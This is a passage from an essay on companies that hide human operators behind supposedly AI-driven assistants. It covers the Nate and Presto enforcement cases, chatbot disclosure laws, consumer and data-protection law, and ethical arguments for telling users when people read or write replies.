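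Reports of users saying explicit things are the closest that a reviewer's account comes to evidence of what users believe, but the belief is still inferred. The same transcript could come from someone who has no idea that anyone will hear, someone who knows that somebody could but considers it unlikely, or someone who knows and doesn't care what a stranger they'll never meet thinks.

Users who know that people may review their chats can still feel alone when they type, and even those who have read the privacy policy may not picture a person reading their messages. Google has told Gemini users not to enter confidential information that they wouldn't want a reviewer to see. OpenAI said in August 2025 that a small team reviews conversations in which ChatGPT users appear to be planning to harm others.

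### What surveys have asked

Researchers who study hidden work often make claims about what the public believes about AI. Rani and Williams, in *Challenging the Myth of AI Autonomy*, call it a common misconception that AI works without human intervention. BI Norwegian Business School quotes Newlands as saying many people don't know that contractors listen to smart speaker recordings, but gives no figure. Both statements are probably right, but users can know that thousands of people label data for chatbots without suspecting that a labeler might read their conversations.

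In 2019, Nathan Malkin and colleagues published a survey of 116 people who owned Amazon or Google smart speakers. Participants heard recordings from their own devices, so that they would judge real examples. Almost half had not known that the company was keeping the recordings permanently and that they could review them. Only about a quarter had ever reviewed any. Participants did not find their own recordings very sensitive, but they were more protective of recordings of children and guests.

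At least a large minority of these owners had probably never considered that a contractor might hear their recordings, because they didn't know the recordings existed. The number who expected no human listener could have been much higher, since some owners who knew about the storage may not have known about the listeners. People who describe their divorce to a chatbot have more to lose than these owners, who had bought a device for timers and music.

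Surveys about worry are even less informative on this point. The Pew Research Center found in 2019 that 54 percent of American smart speaker owners were at least somewhat concerned about how much personal data the devices collected. Those owners may have been thinking of advertisers, hackers or the police. Others may have been unconcerned because they thought no human was listening, or because they knew that people listened and didn't mind.

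Some of the best evidence about chatbots comes from interviews. Jabari Kwesi and colleagues (2025) talked to 21 Americans who had used general-purpose chatbots for their mental health. Some wrongly believed that the law protected these conversations as it would protect what they told a licensed therapist. The researchers suggest that people took the chatbot's apparent empathy as a sign that it was accountable like a human professional. A study of 21 people can't show how common this misconception is. And because the misconception is about legal protection, someone could hold it whether or not they thought a person was reading.

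The most useful survey would ask about specific readers and times. Suppose a woman tells a companion app at midnight that she has been thinking of leaving her husband. Researchers could ask users how likely an employee or contractor is to read her message before the reply arrives, and how likely one is to read it in the following month. They could then ask who wrote the reply. Someone who expects a reader within the month but not before the reply has understood ordinary quality review. Someone who expects neither is unprepared for J., and someone who thinks that staff write the reply may be underestimating the software.

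The researchers would also need to know how the app really works, or they could describe what users believe but not say who was wrong. They would therefore have to recruit users with the company's help or choose an app whose staffing a court case or an audit had already exposed. Workers could supply part of this information. Asia's message codes, for example, would show which replies came from which moderator, and a company that kept the codes could check each user's guess against them.

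## What courts, regulators and disclosure laws require

Two US enforcement cases describe hidden operators in detail, one involving the shopping app Nate and the other a drive-through voice system from Presto Automation. The authorities brought both cases on behalf of investors, although customers also had a false idea of who was doing the work.

### Nate

The shopping app Nate promised to let shoppers "skip the checkout". Someone who found sneakers on a shopping site could tap "buy" in the app, and AI would supposedly choose the size, enter billing and shipping details and confirm the purchase. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme*, the founder, Albert Saniger, told investors that the app did all this without human help, except in a few "edge cases" where the AI failed.

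In April 2025, federal prosecutors in New York charged Saniger with securities fraud and wire fraud, and the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) filed a parallel civil case. Leiva (2025), a lawyer at Holland & Knight, calls these the two agencies' first cases under the Trump administration of AI washing, or exaggerating a product's use of AI.

Prosecutors allege that Nate's real automation rate was "effectively zero percent" and that hundreds of contractors in a Philippine call centre completed the purchases by hand. A natural disaster there in October 2021 left Nate with a backlog of orders, according to the indictment, as quoted by PhilSTAR Life. Saniger then allegedly had an employee set up a second call centre in Romania as a backup. He also allegedly had engineers write simple bots to handle some purchases, after telling investors that Nate didn't use bots.

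The press had published much of this years earlier. The Information reported on Nate's human workers in 2022, according to *A tech CEO has been charged with fraud* (Morris, 2025). Its sources put the manual share at 60 to 100 percent during parts of 2021, according to TechSpot's *Meta's Muse AI used human contractors for some calls* (2026). The lower figure implies more automation than prosecutors allege, though the bots could explain some of the difference. Many employees could not have checked the automation rate, because Saniger allegedly restricted access to the dashboard that showed it and called the data a trade secret.

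Saniger pleaded not guilty in December 2025, and the court released him on a $250,000 bond that lets him live in Spain, according to MLex's *Former Nate CEO pleads not guilty to US fraud charges* (2025). That is the latest reported step in the case, so the account of how Nate worked is still the prosecution's and has not been tested at trial.

### Presto's drive-through voice

The Presto case ended in a settlement, so its facts are official findings that Presto neither admitted nor denied. The SEC's *In the Matter of Presto Automation Inc* (2025) describes how the company's own version of the system worked from September 2022. Speech-recognition software turned a driver's spoken order into text. A worker, usually in the Philippines or India, read the text and entered the order. The system then read a confirmation aloud to the driver.

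People entered every order in this version of Presto's product. They still entered about 70 percent of orders in a more advanced version, which Presto tested at a few restaurants starting in June 2023. Presto had told investors in five filings between October 2022 and May 2023 that the product eliminated human order taking.

Presto also reported "non-intervention" rates of more than 95 percent. It counted only interventions by the restaurant's own staff, so an order typed in entirely by a worker in the Philippines still counted as one without intervention. Investors could easily mistake this rate for the share of orders that software completed alone. Even by Presto's measure, the average across restaurants using its own technology was 85 percent in December 2023.

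Some executives had seen the problem, and one warned in January 2023 that Presto was giving investors the 95 percent figure without disclosing that "AI is doing NONE of the work". This claim overlooks the software's speech recognition, but the software couldn't complete any order without a person.

In January 2025, the SEC ordered Presto not to break the same rules again. It imposed no civil penalty after considering the company's poor finances, its cooperation and the corrections it had already made. Presto had started disclosing its human workers in October 2023, after learning that the SEC was investigating.

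### What a misled user could recover

The SEC considered whether Presto's statements would have mattered to a reasonable investor, but not whether they would have mattered to drive-through customers. It cited a stock analyst who had not known how many orders human workers were taking and would have considered this when rating the shares. In the Nate case, prosecutors say the workers were "mimicking what users believed was being done by automation", but they charged Saniger only with defrauding investors.

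In *Alberto Saniger Mantinan, a/k/a Albert Saniger* (2025), the SEC asks for injunctions, a ban on running public companies, civil penalties and the return of improper gains. It says investors put in more than $42 million and does not mention refunds for shoppers.

A Nate user who received the sneakers she paid for could have sued under a state consumer law, but she would probably have had trouble proving a loss. California's unfair competition law, for example, requires a private plaintiff to have lost money or property. Her stronger complaint is that strangers in a call centre handled her address and perhaps her card details.

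Users have recovered money over hidden human access to their data. Apple denied wrongdoing but agreed to pay $95 million, up to $20 per device, to settle a lawsuit over private conversations that its assistant Siri recorded by accident. In 2023, the home-camera company Ring agreed to pay $5.8 million after the Federal Trade Commission, the main US consumer-protection agency, accused it of letting employees and contractors watch customers' private videos. Neither case compensated anyone for overestimating what software could do. Someone who trusts an AI too much because a person secretly did its work may lose money much later, with a different product, and would struggle to trace the loss to the first company.

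### Laws that require AI disclosure

Laws written specifically for bots and chatbots address the opposite mistake, in which someone takes a machine for a person.

| Law | Applies since | What people must be able to learn | Rule on a person posing as a machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's bot law | July 2019 | That an online bot used to deceive them into a purchase or a vote is a bot | None |
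| New York's companion law | November 2025 | That they are not communicating with a human | None |
| California's SB 243 | January 2026 | That a companion chatbot is not human, if they could reasonably think it was | None |
| EU AI Act, Article 50(1) | August 2026 | That they are interacting with an AI system, unless this is obvious | None |

A company breaks California's bot law, published by Public.Law as *Business and Professions Code section 17941*, only if it intentionally misleads someone about a bot's artificial identity in order to deceive them about the content of the communication and so encourage a purchase or influence a vote. A clear notice that the account is a bot protects the company from liability.

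Hidden operators could even take a company outside this law. *Business and Professions Code section 17940* (Public.Law) defines a bot as an automated account where "all or substantially all" of the actions are not the result of a person. A commentary from ABTL (2019), an association of business trial lawyers, points out that a customer-service account might not qualify if an employee takes over after a few automated exchanges. The company behind Brenda, the apartment chatbot, could have made a similar argument because its operators corrected so many of the replies. If a court had agreed, people who mistook Brenda for a leasing agent would have lost the law's protection because of operators they didn't know about. A bill to amend the definition and the ban, *CA AB410* (LegiScan), stalled in committee in August 2025.

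California's SB 243, signed by Governor Gavin Newsom in October 2025, covers companion chatbots, meaning chatbots that can meet a user's social needs. If a reasonable person could think the chatbot was human, the company must display a notice that the chatbot is "artificially generated and not human" (LegiScan, *Senate Bill No. 243*, 2025). The law excludes bots used only for customer service or a business's own operations (Skadden, *New California ‘Companion Chatbot’ Law Imposes Disclosure, Safety Protocol and Annual Reporting*, 2025). An assistant that only runs errands is also unlikely to meet the definition of a companion.

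If a companion app displays the notice and a contractor then writes some of the replies, the notice is accurate about the software but false about those replies. The conflict is plainer under New York's version, which requires the company to tell users at the start, and at least every three hours in a long conversation, that they are not communicating with a human. Neither law provides for a human taking over. A company that displayed the required words throughout would mislead users into thinking that only a machine was replying.

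SB 243 also lets users sue for at least $1,000 in damages, but only if a breach of the law injured them, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*. Concealing an operator is not clearly a breach. The section that contains the notice may change, since legislators considered amendments to it in 2026. One bill had reached the Assembly's appropriations committee by July, according to LegiScan's *CA SB300*.

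The EU's rule is the broadest. Under Article 50(1) of the AI Act, companies must design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people know, by the first interaction at the latest, that they are dealing with AI. The European Commission's 2025 proposal to postpone parts of the Act did not change this duty. The rule does not require another notice when a person takes over from the software.

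All three companion and AI laws also apply only if there is an AI system. AGORA's *California SB-243 (Companion chatbots)*, for instance, reproduces a definition of a companion chatbot as "an artificial intelligence system". If a company sold an "AI girlfriend" whose every message came from a worker like Michael Geoffrey Asia, it could argue that these laws did not apply to it. TechSpot reported that Meta promised disclosures before any public release of Muse's human callers, but none of the four laws expressly requires such disclosures.

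### A medical appointment

General laws on deception and personal data may fill this gap. Suppose the user in the opening example has chest pains and asks her assistant to book a cardiologist appointment, typing in her symptoms, date of birth and insurance number. The company advertises that "our AI makes your calls", but it passes her request to an outside call centre. A contractor there phones the clinic and describes her symptoms to the receptionist, and the app tells her that it has booked her in for Tuesday.

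The AI disclosure laws don't help the patient. Article 50 of the EU AI Act only requires the company to make clear to her that the app is an AI product, and she knew that from the start. If software had phoned a clinic in the EU, the receptionist would also have had a right to know she was talking to an AI. But a contractor phoned, so the receptionist was right to think she was talking to a person, and only the patient had a false belief about who made the call.

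### Whether the company deceived her

In the United States, Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans deceptive commercial practices. Under the basic test the FTC has used since 1983, a claim or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a customer acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect her choices. The agency doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone, and it presumes that express claims are material.

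"Our AI makes your calls" is an express claim, and it was false for this call. The company could argue that software makes most of its calls and that customers understand the slogan as a general description. That defense seems weak if people handle a large share of the calls, as they did at Google Duplex, but stronger if they handle one in a thousand. Mentioning "trained partners" deep in the terms of service probably wouldn't help, because the FTC does not accept fine print as a correction for a misleading headline.

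The result is less certain if the company advertised only that it would "get your calls made", because the FTC would have to show that the company's silence about its human operators misled people. An app that is called an AI assistant and reports "I called the clinic" gives users good reason to think software made the call, but no court has settled whether that is enough.

The company would also argue that the caller's identity was immaterial, since she wanted an appointment and got one. This is probably its best defence for a salon booking. For an appointment about chest pains, she could reply that she would have left out her symptoms, or phoned the clinic herself, if she had known a stranger would read her message. People in the virtual-interviewer experiment feared judgement less from a machine, which supports her argument. A survey asking the company's customers what they would have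 done differently would be better evidence.

FTC staff warned companies in 2023 against advertising products as AI-powered when they contained no AI. The agency's later cases have often concerned software that did not work as advertised. It required DoNotPay, which sold a "robot lawyer", to pay $193,000 and warn past subscribers about the service's limits. The FTC has also acted against deception about who users are talking to. In 2016, Ashley Madison settled FTC charges that it had used fake profiles of women to attract paying members. The legal test for software posing as a woman is the same for a contractor posing as software, but applying it to the contractor is still an interpretation.

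Only the FTC can enforce Section 5, so the patient could complain to the agency but could not sue under that section herself. A 2021 Supreme Court decision made it harder for the FTC to obtain refunds through the courts, though companies still agree to pay them in settlements. To sue, she would have to use a state law and, in California, would usually have to show a financial loss. A paid subscription would help, because she could argue that she had paid for an automated service and not received one.

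EU law would probably serve her better. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive bans false or deceptive information that is likely to lead an average consumer to make a "transactional decision" they would not otherwise have made. The ban covers information about a product's main characteristics, which include how a company provides it. Whether a person or a program makes the calls fits that description well. The directive also covers misleading omissions, and consumers harmed by a breach must have access to remedies such as compensation, a price reduction or ending the contract.

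A deceived customer would still have to link the deception to a transactional decision. Subscribing to the app clearly counts, but typing in her symptoms for a particular call after subscribing is harder to classify. The EU's courts interpret the term broadly and have treated entering a shop as a transactional decision, but extending it to what a customer tells an assistant would be a new step.

### Who received her medical details

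How data-protection law applies to the same call depends only on what happened to the patient's information and what the company told her about it, not on whether she overestimated the AI.

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), when the company collects her details, it must tell her who will receive them, or at least which categories of recipient. It must also tell her if it intends to send them outside the EU. European regulators' guidance treats an outside firm that handles data for the company as a recipient, so the privacy notice should cover the call centre.

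The law is less clear about how precise the notice must be. The regulators recommend naming the recipient's type of activity, industry and location. "Call centres in the Philippines that phone businesses for you" would satisfy this, while "service providers" would not. But the guidance does not bind courts, and the GDPR does not expressly require a company to say whether a recipient will use people or software. A vague notice might list the call centre without making readers realise that a contractor could phone their clinic.

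Whether the company employs the callers itself may matter too. In a 2023 case about a Finnish bank, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that employees who consult a customer's data on their employer's instructions do not count as "recipients" when the customer asks who has received it. By that reasoning, a company that hired its own callers might not have to list them, even though the patient would have told her symptoms to a stranger either way. She could still rely on the GDPR's general duty to handle data fairly and transparently, but courts have yet to decide what that duty requires of a hidden operator.

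Her message also contains health data, which the GDPR protects more strictly. The company needs a specific justification to use it, most likely her explicit consent, which must be informed. The regulators don't require a consent request to name every outside firm that will handle the data. But she could make the plausible, untested argument that her consent to let software process her symptoms didn't cover a person reading them aloud over the phone.

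Regulators have acted against undisclosed listeners before. In August 2019, after the press obtained contractors' recordings from Google's voice assistant, Hamburg's data-protection authority opened proceedings to bar Google's staff and contractors from reviewing such recordings for three months. Google paused the reviews across the EU. Those contractors listened after the assistant had answered, whereas the cardiology caller needed the information to do the job. The company would therefore find it easier to justify the caller's access than its own failure to disclose that access.

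American patients have less protection than many expect. HIPAA, the main federal law on medical privacy, binds clinics, insurers and the firms that work for them. It generally does not bind an app that a patient chooses, even when the app handles the same information as the clinic's receptionist. A case against the app's company would then depend largely on what the company had promised. The online therapy service BetterHelp paid $7.8 million in an FTC settlement after allegedly sharing customers' health information with advertisers despite promises to keep it private. A cardiology app that had promised "no human ever sees your messages" would be in a similar position if staff read them. An app that had promised nothing would be harder to pursue.

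In the EU, the patient can ask the company who received her data. The company must normally name the actual recipients, as the Court of Justice decided in a 2023 case against the Austrian postal service. She would learn the name of the call centre but probably not the name of the caller. She could then claim compensation, including for distress. Under a later ruling in another case against the same postal service, she must prove that the breach harmed her, though the harm need not be serious. But she would first have to suspect that someone other than the software had received her symptoms.

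## What deployers owe users about who is behind an assistant

The law seldom expressly requires a company to reveal a hidden operator, but the company may still owe its users that information. Three of the four main arguments for this duty concern users, who rely on an assistant, confide in it and sometimes become attached to it. The fourth concerns the operators.

### Relying on the software

The argument from reliance runs as follows:

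1. Users decide what to delegate to an assistant by what they think its software can do.
2. A hidden operator gives them a false idea of this, and they can't correct it from what they see.
3. Acting on that false idea can harm them.
4. A company that causes a harmful mistake and can cheaply correct it should do so.
5. The company should therefore tell users how much of the work people do.

The harm in the third premise can be substantial, because someone who trusts weak software can do worse than someone who has none. According to Sataua (2026), in *Meet ChatTJB, the ‘AI’ chatbot with no AI*, Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave of the Wharton business school found that people with an AI's help were more accurate when the AI was right, but 15 percentage points less accurate than people without AI when it was wrong.

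Sharkey and Sharkey (2020), in *We need to talk about deception in social robotics!*, argue that deception doesn't require intent. By that standard, a company that only wanted the calls to get through can still have deceived people. Sharkey and Sharkey point to people with dementia who mistake a toy doll for a real baby, although its makers designed it for children. They consider such deception wrong when it harms individuals or society, for example by leading people to give a robot decisions it can't handle. They doubt that a robot minding a child could tell whether the child was picking up scissors for a craft project or to poke into a toaster. A hidden operator could tell the difference, which would make the robot look fit to mind children.

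One objection to the first premise is that users care about results. Someone who wants a haircut on Thursday may trust the service and have no opinion about its software. This objection seems right about many errands. It leaves the company with a narrower duty to be accurate about how reliable the service is and to warn users before it withdraws the human operators. Whether the company owes users more depends on the size of carry-over, which has not yet been measured.

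Deployers should disclose human operators even when those operators make a service safer. Jonathan Grudin and Richard Jacques described in 2019 how developers who had found good chatbots harder to build than expected were turning to "humbots", teams of people and software in which people handle the difficult queries. Another objection to disclosure is that if a rule discouraged such teams, users would be left with the software's failures. But deployers can employ operators openly. Carnegie Mellon University told the public that its chatbot Evorus recruited online workers to answer questions and vote on the best answer, and that the system relied on them less as it learned.

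Vague disclosure could still make users less safe. A user who reads that "our team checks every answer" will probably check less herself, and if staff look at only one answer in fifty, she is worse off than if the company had said nothing. Longoni and colleagues' experiments suggest that human checkers reassure people, so a company that mentions its checkers should say how often they check.

### Confiding in a machine

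The argument from confidentiality does not depend on what users think software can do:

1. People tell a machine things they would not tell a stranger.
2. They are entitled to choose which strangers hear those things.
3. A hidden operator hears them without the user having made that choice.
4. The company should therefore tell users, before they type, that a person may read their words.

The virtual-interviewer experiment supports the first premise, since people feared judgement less when they thought software was in control. A large field experiment shows that customers of an ordinary business also adjust to whoever is reading. In *More Than a Bot?*, Gnewuch, Morana and colleagues (2023) worked with a telecommunications company whose chat service introduced itself as "Lisa, an automated chatbot". Employees stepped in when Lisa could not answer, but the company had not told customers about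 them.

For two weeks in February 2019, the researchers randomly assigned 8,966 customers to four groups. One group read in Lisa's welcome message that a human colleague would read any question Lisa couldn't answer. Another learned about the colleague only when Lisa passed a question on. A third group got both notices, and the fourth saw only a message that Lisa was looking for an answer. Customers who knew about the colleague wrote more as they would to a person, in longer and more natural sentences instead of keywords. A second experiment, conducted online, found the same effect and traced it to a wish to make a good impression.

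These customers changed how they wrote, but that doesn't prove they held anything back. People have little to hide when they ask about a phone bill. Some may even be more open with a person. ThePrint reports that conversations on ChatTJB, a chatbot openly answered by people, can become more candid once users realise that a person is replying. But those users could stop writing when they found out, so their candour is compatible with the second premise.

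The best-known objection to notices, that nobody reads them, is a strong case against relying on the terms of service, but people do take in a notice that appears in the conversation. In an experiment by Jonathan Obar and Anne Oeldorf-Hirsch, 543 students signed up for a fictitious social network. About three quarters skipped the privacy policy, and 98 percent missed a clause in the terms of service that gave the company their first-born child. Gnewuch and colleagues showed 120 people a video of a customer's chat and asked them to rate, from 1 to 7, how strongly they believed that a person had been involved.

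| Notices in the video | Average belief that a person was involved |
|---|---|
| None | 1.5 |
| In the welcome message | 3.8 |
| At the handover | 6.2 |
| Both | 6.1 |

People paid to watch a video probably read more carefully than customers in a hurry, but the handover notice still convinced them far better than the robot's announcement convinced the adults in Nasir and colleagues' experiment. Answers to the welcome notice varied widely, which is reasonable because it said only that a person might step in. The welcome notice is more useful for confidentiality, though, because by the time a handover notice appears, the customer has already typed the message that a person is about to read.

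### Becoming attached

The argument from respect applies to assistants that people treat as friends or partners:

1. Someone who forms a bond has a strong interest in knowing who the other party is.
2. A company that sells a companion invites its users to form one.
3. If hidden operators write the replies, the user forms the bond under a false belief about the other party.
4. By hiding the operators, the company takes away her chance to decide whether she wants this relationship.
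5. It should therefore tell her before the bond forms.

Danaher's *Robot Betrayal* helps explain why the fourth premise is plausible. It separates three ways a robot can deceive people: by misleading them about the outside world, by seeming to have an ability or feeling it lacks, and by concealing one it has. Danaher does not think the second usually counts as deception. People can only judge one another's feelings from behaviour, so a robot that consistently behaves as if it cares gives its user the best evidence of caring that anyone can have. The third is the most serious, for example when a robot turns its eyes away from someone while a hidden camera keeps filming.

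How serious concealment is depends on the relationship. Following the philosopher Avishai Margalit, Danaher contrasts "thin" relations, such as a purchase, with "thick" ones, such as friendship, which rest on a shared history and a sense of belonging. Thick relations carry duties of loyalty, and Danaher regards concealment that undermines such a relation as betrayal. Members of the public seem to agree, at least about hidden cameras. AIhub's *Will humans accept robots that can lie?* (2024) describes a survey of 498 people, who disapproved most of a cleaning robot that filmed without telling anyone.

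Danaher writes about robots, not hidden operators, but a companion app with a hidden operator resembles his robot with the camera, because someone the user can't see is watching. His defence of robots that seem to care doesn't justify such an app. A worker wrote the caring messages, so they are poor evidence of how the software would treat the user if the worker left.

Danaher also proposes a test to determine whose motives a robot's signals serve, and the test is named after the play *Cyrano de Bergerac*. In the play, Cyrano writes love letters for the handsome Christian, and Roxane falls in love with a man who doesn't exist. Cyrano wrote out of love for her, while Michael Geoffrey Asia wrote to strangers for pay, at five cents a message.

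The argument from respect requires only that a user can decide with true information, so it holds even if telling people often changes little. The children in *The wizard and I* felt just as close to a robot when they knew about its operator. Sharkey and Sharkey doubt that a robot could prevent attachment by constantly reminding people that it is a machine, and they worry that the reminders would spoil the comfort some people get from it. This would be a serious problem if disclosure were meant to prevent attachment. But a user who knows that contractors write the replies and still looks forward to them has decided with true information, so the company has not wronged her in this way.

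The objection does succeed for people who can't understand the information, such as someone with advanced dementia. For sensitive uses like these, Sharkey and Sharkey would prohibit a robot until its manufacturer provides convincing evidence that it benefits people. A company that wanted to sell care homes a companion with hidden human operators would then have to justify the arrangement before any resident used it.

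### The people who do the work

The fourth argument starts from the operators' interests:

1. People tend to treat a machine with less consideration than a person.
2. A company that hides its operators exposes them to that treatment and gives the software credit for their work.
3. It also prevents users from objecting to the operators' pay or conditions.
4. The company should therefore acknowledge that people do the work.

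Gnewuch and colleagues cite research by Hill and others in which people used more profanity with a chatbot than with a human. Some of Vero's operators also reported rude treatment. Disclosure might reduce this rudeness, but it would not fix other problems with these jobs, such as the tedium of highlighting dates in emails for 12 hours. Big Medium's *The Humans Hiding Behind the Chatbots* quotes a worker from Ellen Huet's reporting on scheduling assistants who found the work "either really boring or incredibly frustrating". Another was looking forward to a bot taking over the job.

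Disclosure can also give staff more work. When customers in the field experiment learned about Lisa's colleagues and began writing in full sentences, the software understood fewer of their messages and passed more of them to staff. Lisa sorted each message into one of a set of known requests and sent a prepared answer only if it was more than 95 percent confident. This problem is probably smaller now, because current language models handle polite, ordinary sentences well.

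Some operators may prefer to stay unknown, especially if users are likely to pursue them, as the married man with the beach house pursued Brenda. A company can protect them by disclosing that a person is there without giving a name. In their experiment, Gnewuch and colleagues measured how much work the staff had, but not whether they wanted customers to know about them.

### Lost trust and lost sales

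Companies also fear that honesty will drive customers away. Most of the studies that Gnewuch and colleagues review are about telling customers that they are dealing with an AI. Luo and colleagues found that customers bought less after learning that they were talking to a chatbot. Mozafari and colleagues found that this disclosure reduced trust when the service was critical, but increased it when the service failed. Neither result shows what happens when customers learn that a person is involved. If they buy less from a bot because they think it knows less than a human, revealing the human might help sales. Duckbill already advertises its specialists to the customers of its own assistant.

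Timing seems to matter as well. Huang and Dootson found that customers became more aggressive when they learned only after a chatbot failed that they could have reached an employee. A company that fears a bad reaction therefore has some reason to mention its staff early.

A company may lose customers by disclosing that people help run its assistant. If customers leave because they understand the arrangement and dislike it, their leaving is evidence that the information mattered to them, and the company has no good reason to withhold it just to keep sales that depended on their not knowing. The company has a better complaint if customers misunderstand the notice, for instance by concluding that people handle every call when they handle one in a hundred. It should then publish the real share, because without any notice customers would wrongly assume that people handle none.

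### A draft, a phone call and a crisis

Lisa's staff could accept the answer the software suggested, edit it or write a new one. Only their changes could mislead users about the software, so the argument from reliance is stronger the more often staff make them. The argument from confidentiality applies in full even if staff never change an answer, because a person still reads each message. The company should therefore tell users this at the start.

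When a contractor phones a salon or clinic for a user, the two have almost no relationship, so the argument from respect hardly applies. Reliance matters more, because people are most likely to be covering for weak software on phone calls. Confidentiality matters much more when the call reveals symptoms or a disputed debt than when it reveals a preferred haircut. The Meta employee who begged the company to make human calling a setting was roughly right. A user could then let contractors book her haircuts but not her medical appointments, even if the software sometimes failed to get her one.

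The hardest case is a crisis counsellor who takes over from a bot. Suppose a man texting a helpline's bot mentions that he has pills beside him. The counsellor should step in at once, because a consent screen could delay help or make him leave. Here, getting him human help matters more than letting him choose who reads his messages. But the helpline could have told him in its first message that a person would join if he seemed to be in danger.

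It seems better for the counsellor to say that he is human, though this is less obvious. If he goes on writing as the bot, the man could easily ask whether anyone is really there, and the counsellor would then have to lie or admit to having pretended. If the man found out later, he might not contact the helpline again. He may worry less about being judged if he thinks he is talking to a bot, but Ho and colleagues found that people felt about as much comfort whether they were told their partner was a bot or a person. Their participants discussed everyday worries, not suicide, and there is no evidence from crises.

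Crisis Text Line shows that a helpline can use software without hiding its people. According to its *On Mental Health, Data, and Why Your Privacy Matters*, an algorithm identifies texters at imminent risk with 86 percent effectiveness and connects them faster to a trained volunteer, who replies openly as a person. The service's terms inform users less well. Under its *Privacy Policy*, people agree to the policy each time they start a conversation, but few people in crisis will have read it. In January 2022, Politico reported that the service had shared anonymised conversation data with Loris, a customer-service software company it had founded. Crisis Text Line ended the arrangement within days, after strong criticism.

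### ChatTJB, an assistant that is openly human

ChatTJB looks like any other chatbot, but a person types the answers. Tucker Bryant, a former Google employee, launched it in April 2026 as an art project about people's dependence on AI. That summer he paid $6,000 for a San Francisco billboard advertising it as "powered by AI", with an asterisked note defining AI as "average individual". Sataua reports that people sent more than 100,000 prompts after the billboard went up, peaking at over 5,000 an hour. More than 10,000 people applied to help answer them.

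Anyone who gets the joke learns nothing false about AI. *How to describe and evaluate "deception" phenomena* (Coeckelbergh, 2017) compares illusions created by technology to stage magic, and Sharkey and Sharkey accept the comparison for audiences who know they are watching a trick. But some people may miss the joke. In Bryant's photograph of the billboard, a tree branch covers part of the disclaimer. ChatTJB's entry on Product Hunt, a website that lists new products, attributes every answer to a "single, auditable reasoning agent", which readers who don't know about Bryant could mistake for an ordinary technical description.

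Even users who understand the joke can be wrong about who will read their messages. On August 10, *Ex-Google Employee Gets Flooded With Submissions For 'ChatTJB' Bot* (Maxwell, 2026) called Bryant the site's sole operator. Two days later, Sataua quoted him as having "mostly stopped answering", with volunteers taking over. One user had written on the first night of a honeymoon to ask whether it was all right not to feel completely relaxed. Someone who read Maxwell's article and sent a similar message that week might have thought Bryant was reading it when a volunteer was. To fully meet the argument from confidentiality, a site should therefore tell users that they are writing to a human and whether that means one known person or any of a large group of strangers.

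ChatTJB's popularity shows that people will use an openly human service and even wait hours for a reply. But it is weak evidence that a commercial assistant could disclose its human operators without losing customers, since ChatTJB is free and people use it because a human answers. Shaw told Sataua that ChatTJB's success does not mean people generally prefer slow or inefficient tools.

### Which disclosure corrects which mistake

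A company can disclose its operators in at least five ways, and each corrects different mistakes.

| Form of disclosure | What the software can do | Who receives the user's words | Who is replying |
|---|---|---|---|
| A line in the terms | Barely helps, because few people read it | Barely helps, for the same reason | Barely helps |
| A notice at handover | Shows where the software stopped | Helps only with what she types next | Corrects the mistake as it arises |
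| Consent before a person sees data | Hints that the software may not manage alone | Corrects the mistake in time for her to refuse | Tells her a person is involved, but not in which replies |
| A record of who did each step | Corrects the mistake for her own tasks | Tells her afterwards | Tells her afterwards |
| Published rates of human involvement | Can correct the mistake before she delegates anything | Gives only the odds | Gives only the odds |

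Consent is the best protection for private information, but people stop reading a question that appears too often. A company could ask once for each kind of task and again when the information is unusually sensitive. The question should be specific, such as "A contractor will read your symptoms and phone the clinic. Allow this, or let the software try?" Without the software option, a user who refuses loses the service, so her consent means less.

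A record is most useful for helping users decide how much to rely on the assistant. For the salon booking on Duckbill's page, it would show that a person made the phone call. In the earlier example of fallback, the user saw 20 successes and estimated the software's success rate at 95 percent. With a record, she would see that people had finished about 8 of those errands. Applying the same formula to the other 12, she would estimate (12 + 1) / (20 + 2), or 59 percent, which is almost exactly right. For drafts, the record should distinguish replies a person approved unchanged from those a person rewrote.

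Published rates help people who have not yet used the service, but an overall rate can hide large differences between tasks. In the same example, human operators handle 40 percent of errands overall, but 5 percent of simple bookings and 75 percent of disputes. Only the separate rates would give her reason not to trust the software with her hospital bill. The company must also count everyone involved, including workers abroad, whom Presto's "non-intervention" rate left out.

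If the company sends errands to people when it predicts the software will fail, records and rates can't fully show what the software can do. Suppose the company sends 40 percent of errands to people and the software completes all the rest. The software might have failed all the errands sent to people, or completed them all, so its true success rate could be anywhere from 60 to 100 percent. To find out, the company would have to let the software attempt a random sample of errands alone, preferably harmless test errands, and publish the result. Kelley did much the same in 1984 when he removed himself from the last stage of his calendar study.

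Users would still have to trust the company's figures. Sharkey and Sharkey suggest a quality mark for robots that pass a set of ethical checks, including one for transparency. An inspector awarding a similar mark to assistants could compare the published rates with the call centre's invoices, which would show how many hours of human work the company paid for.
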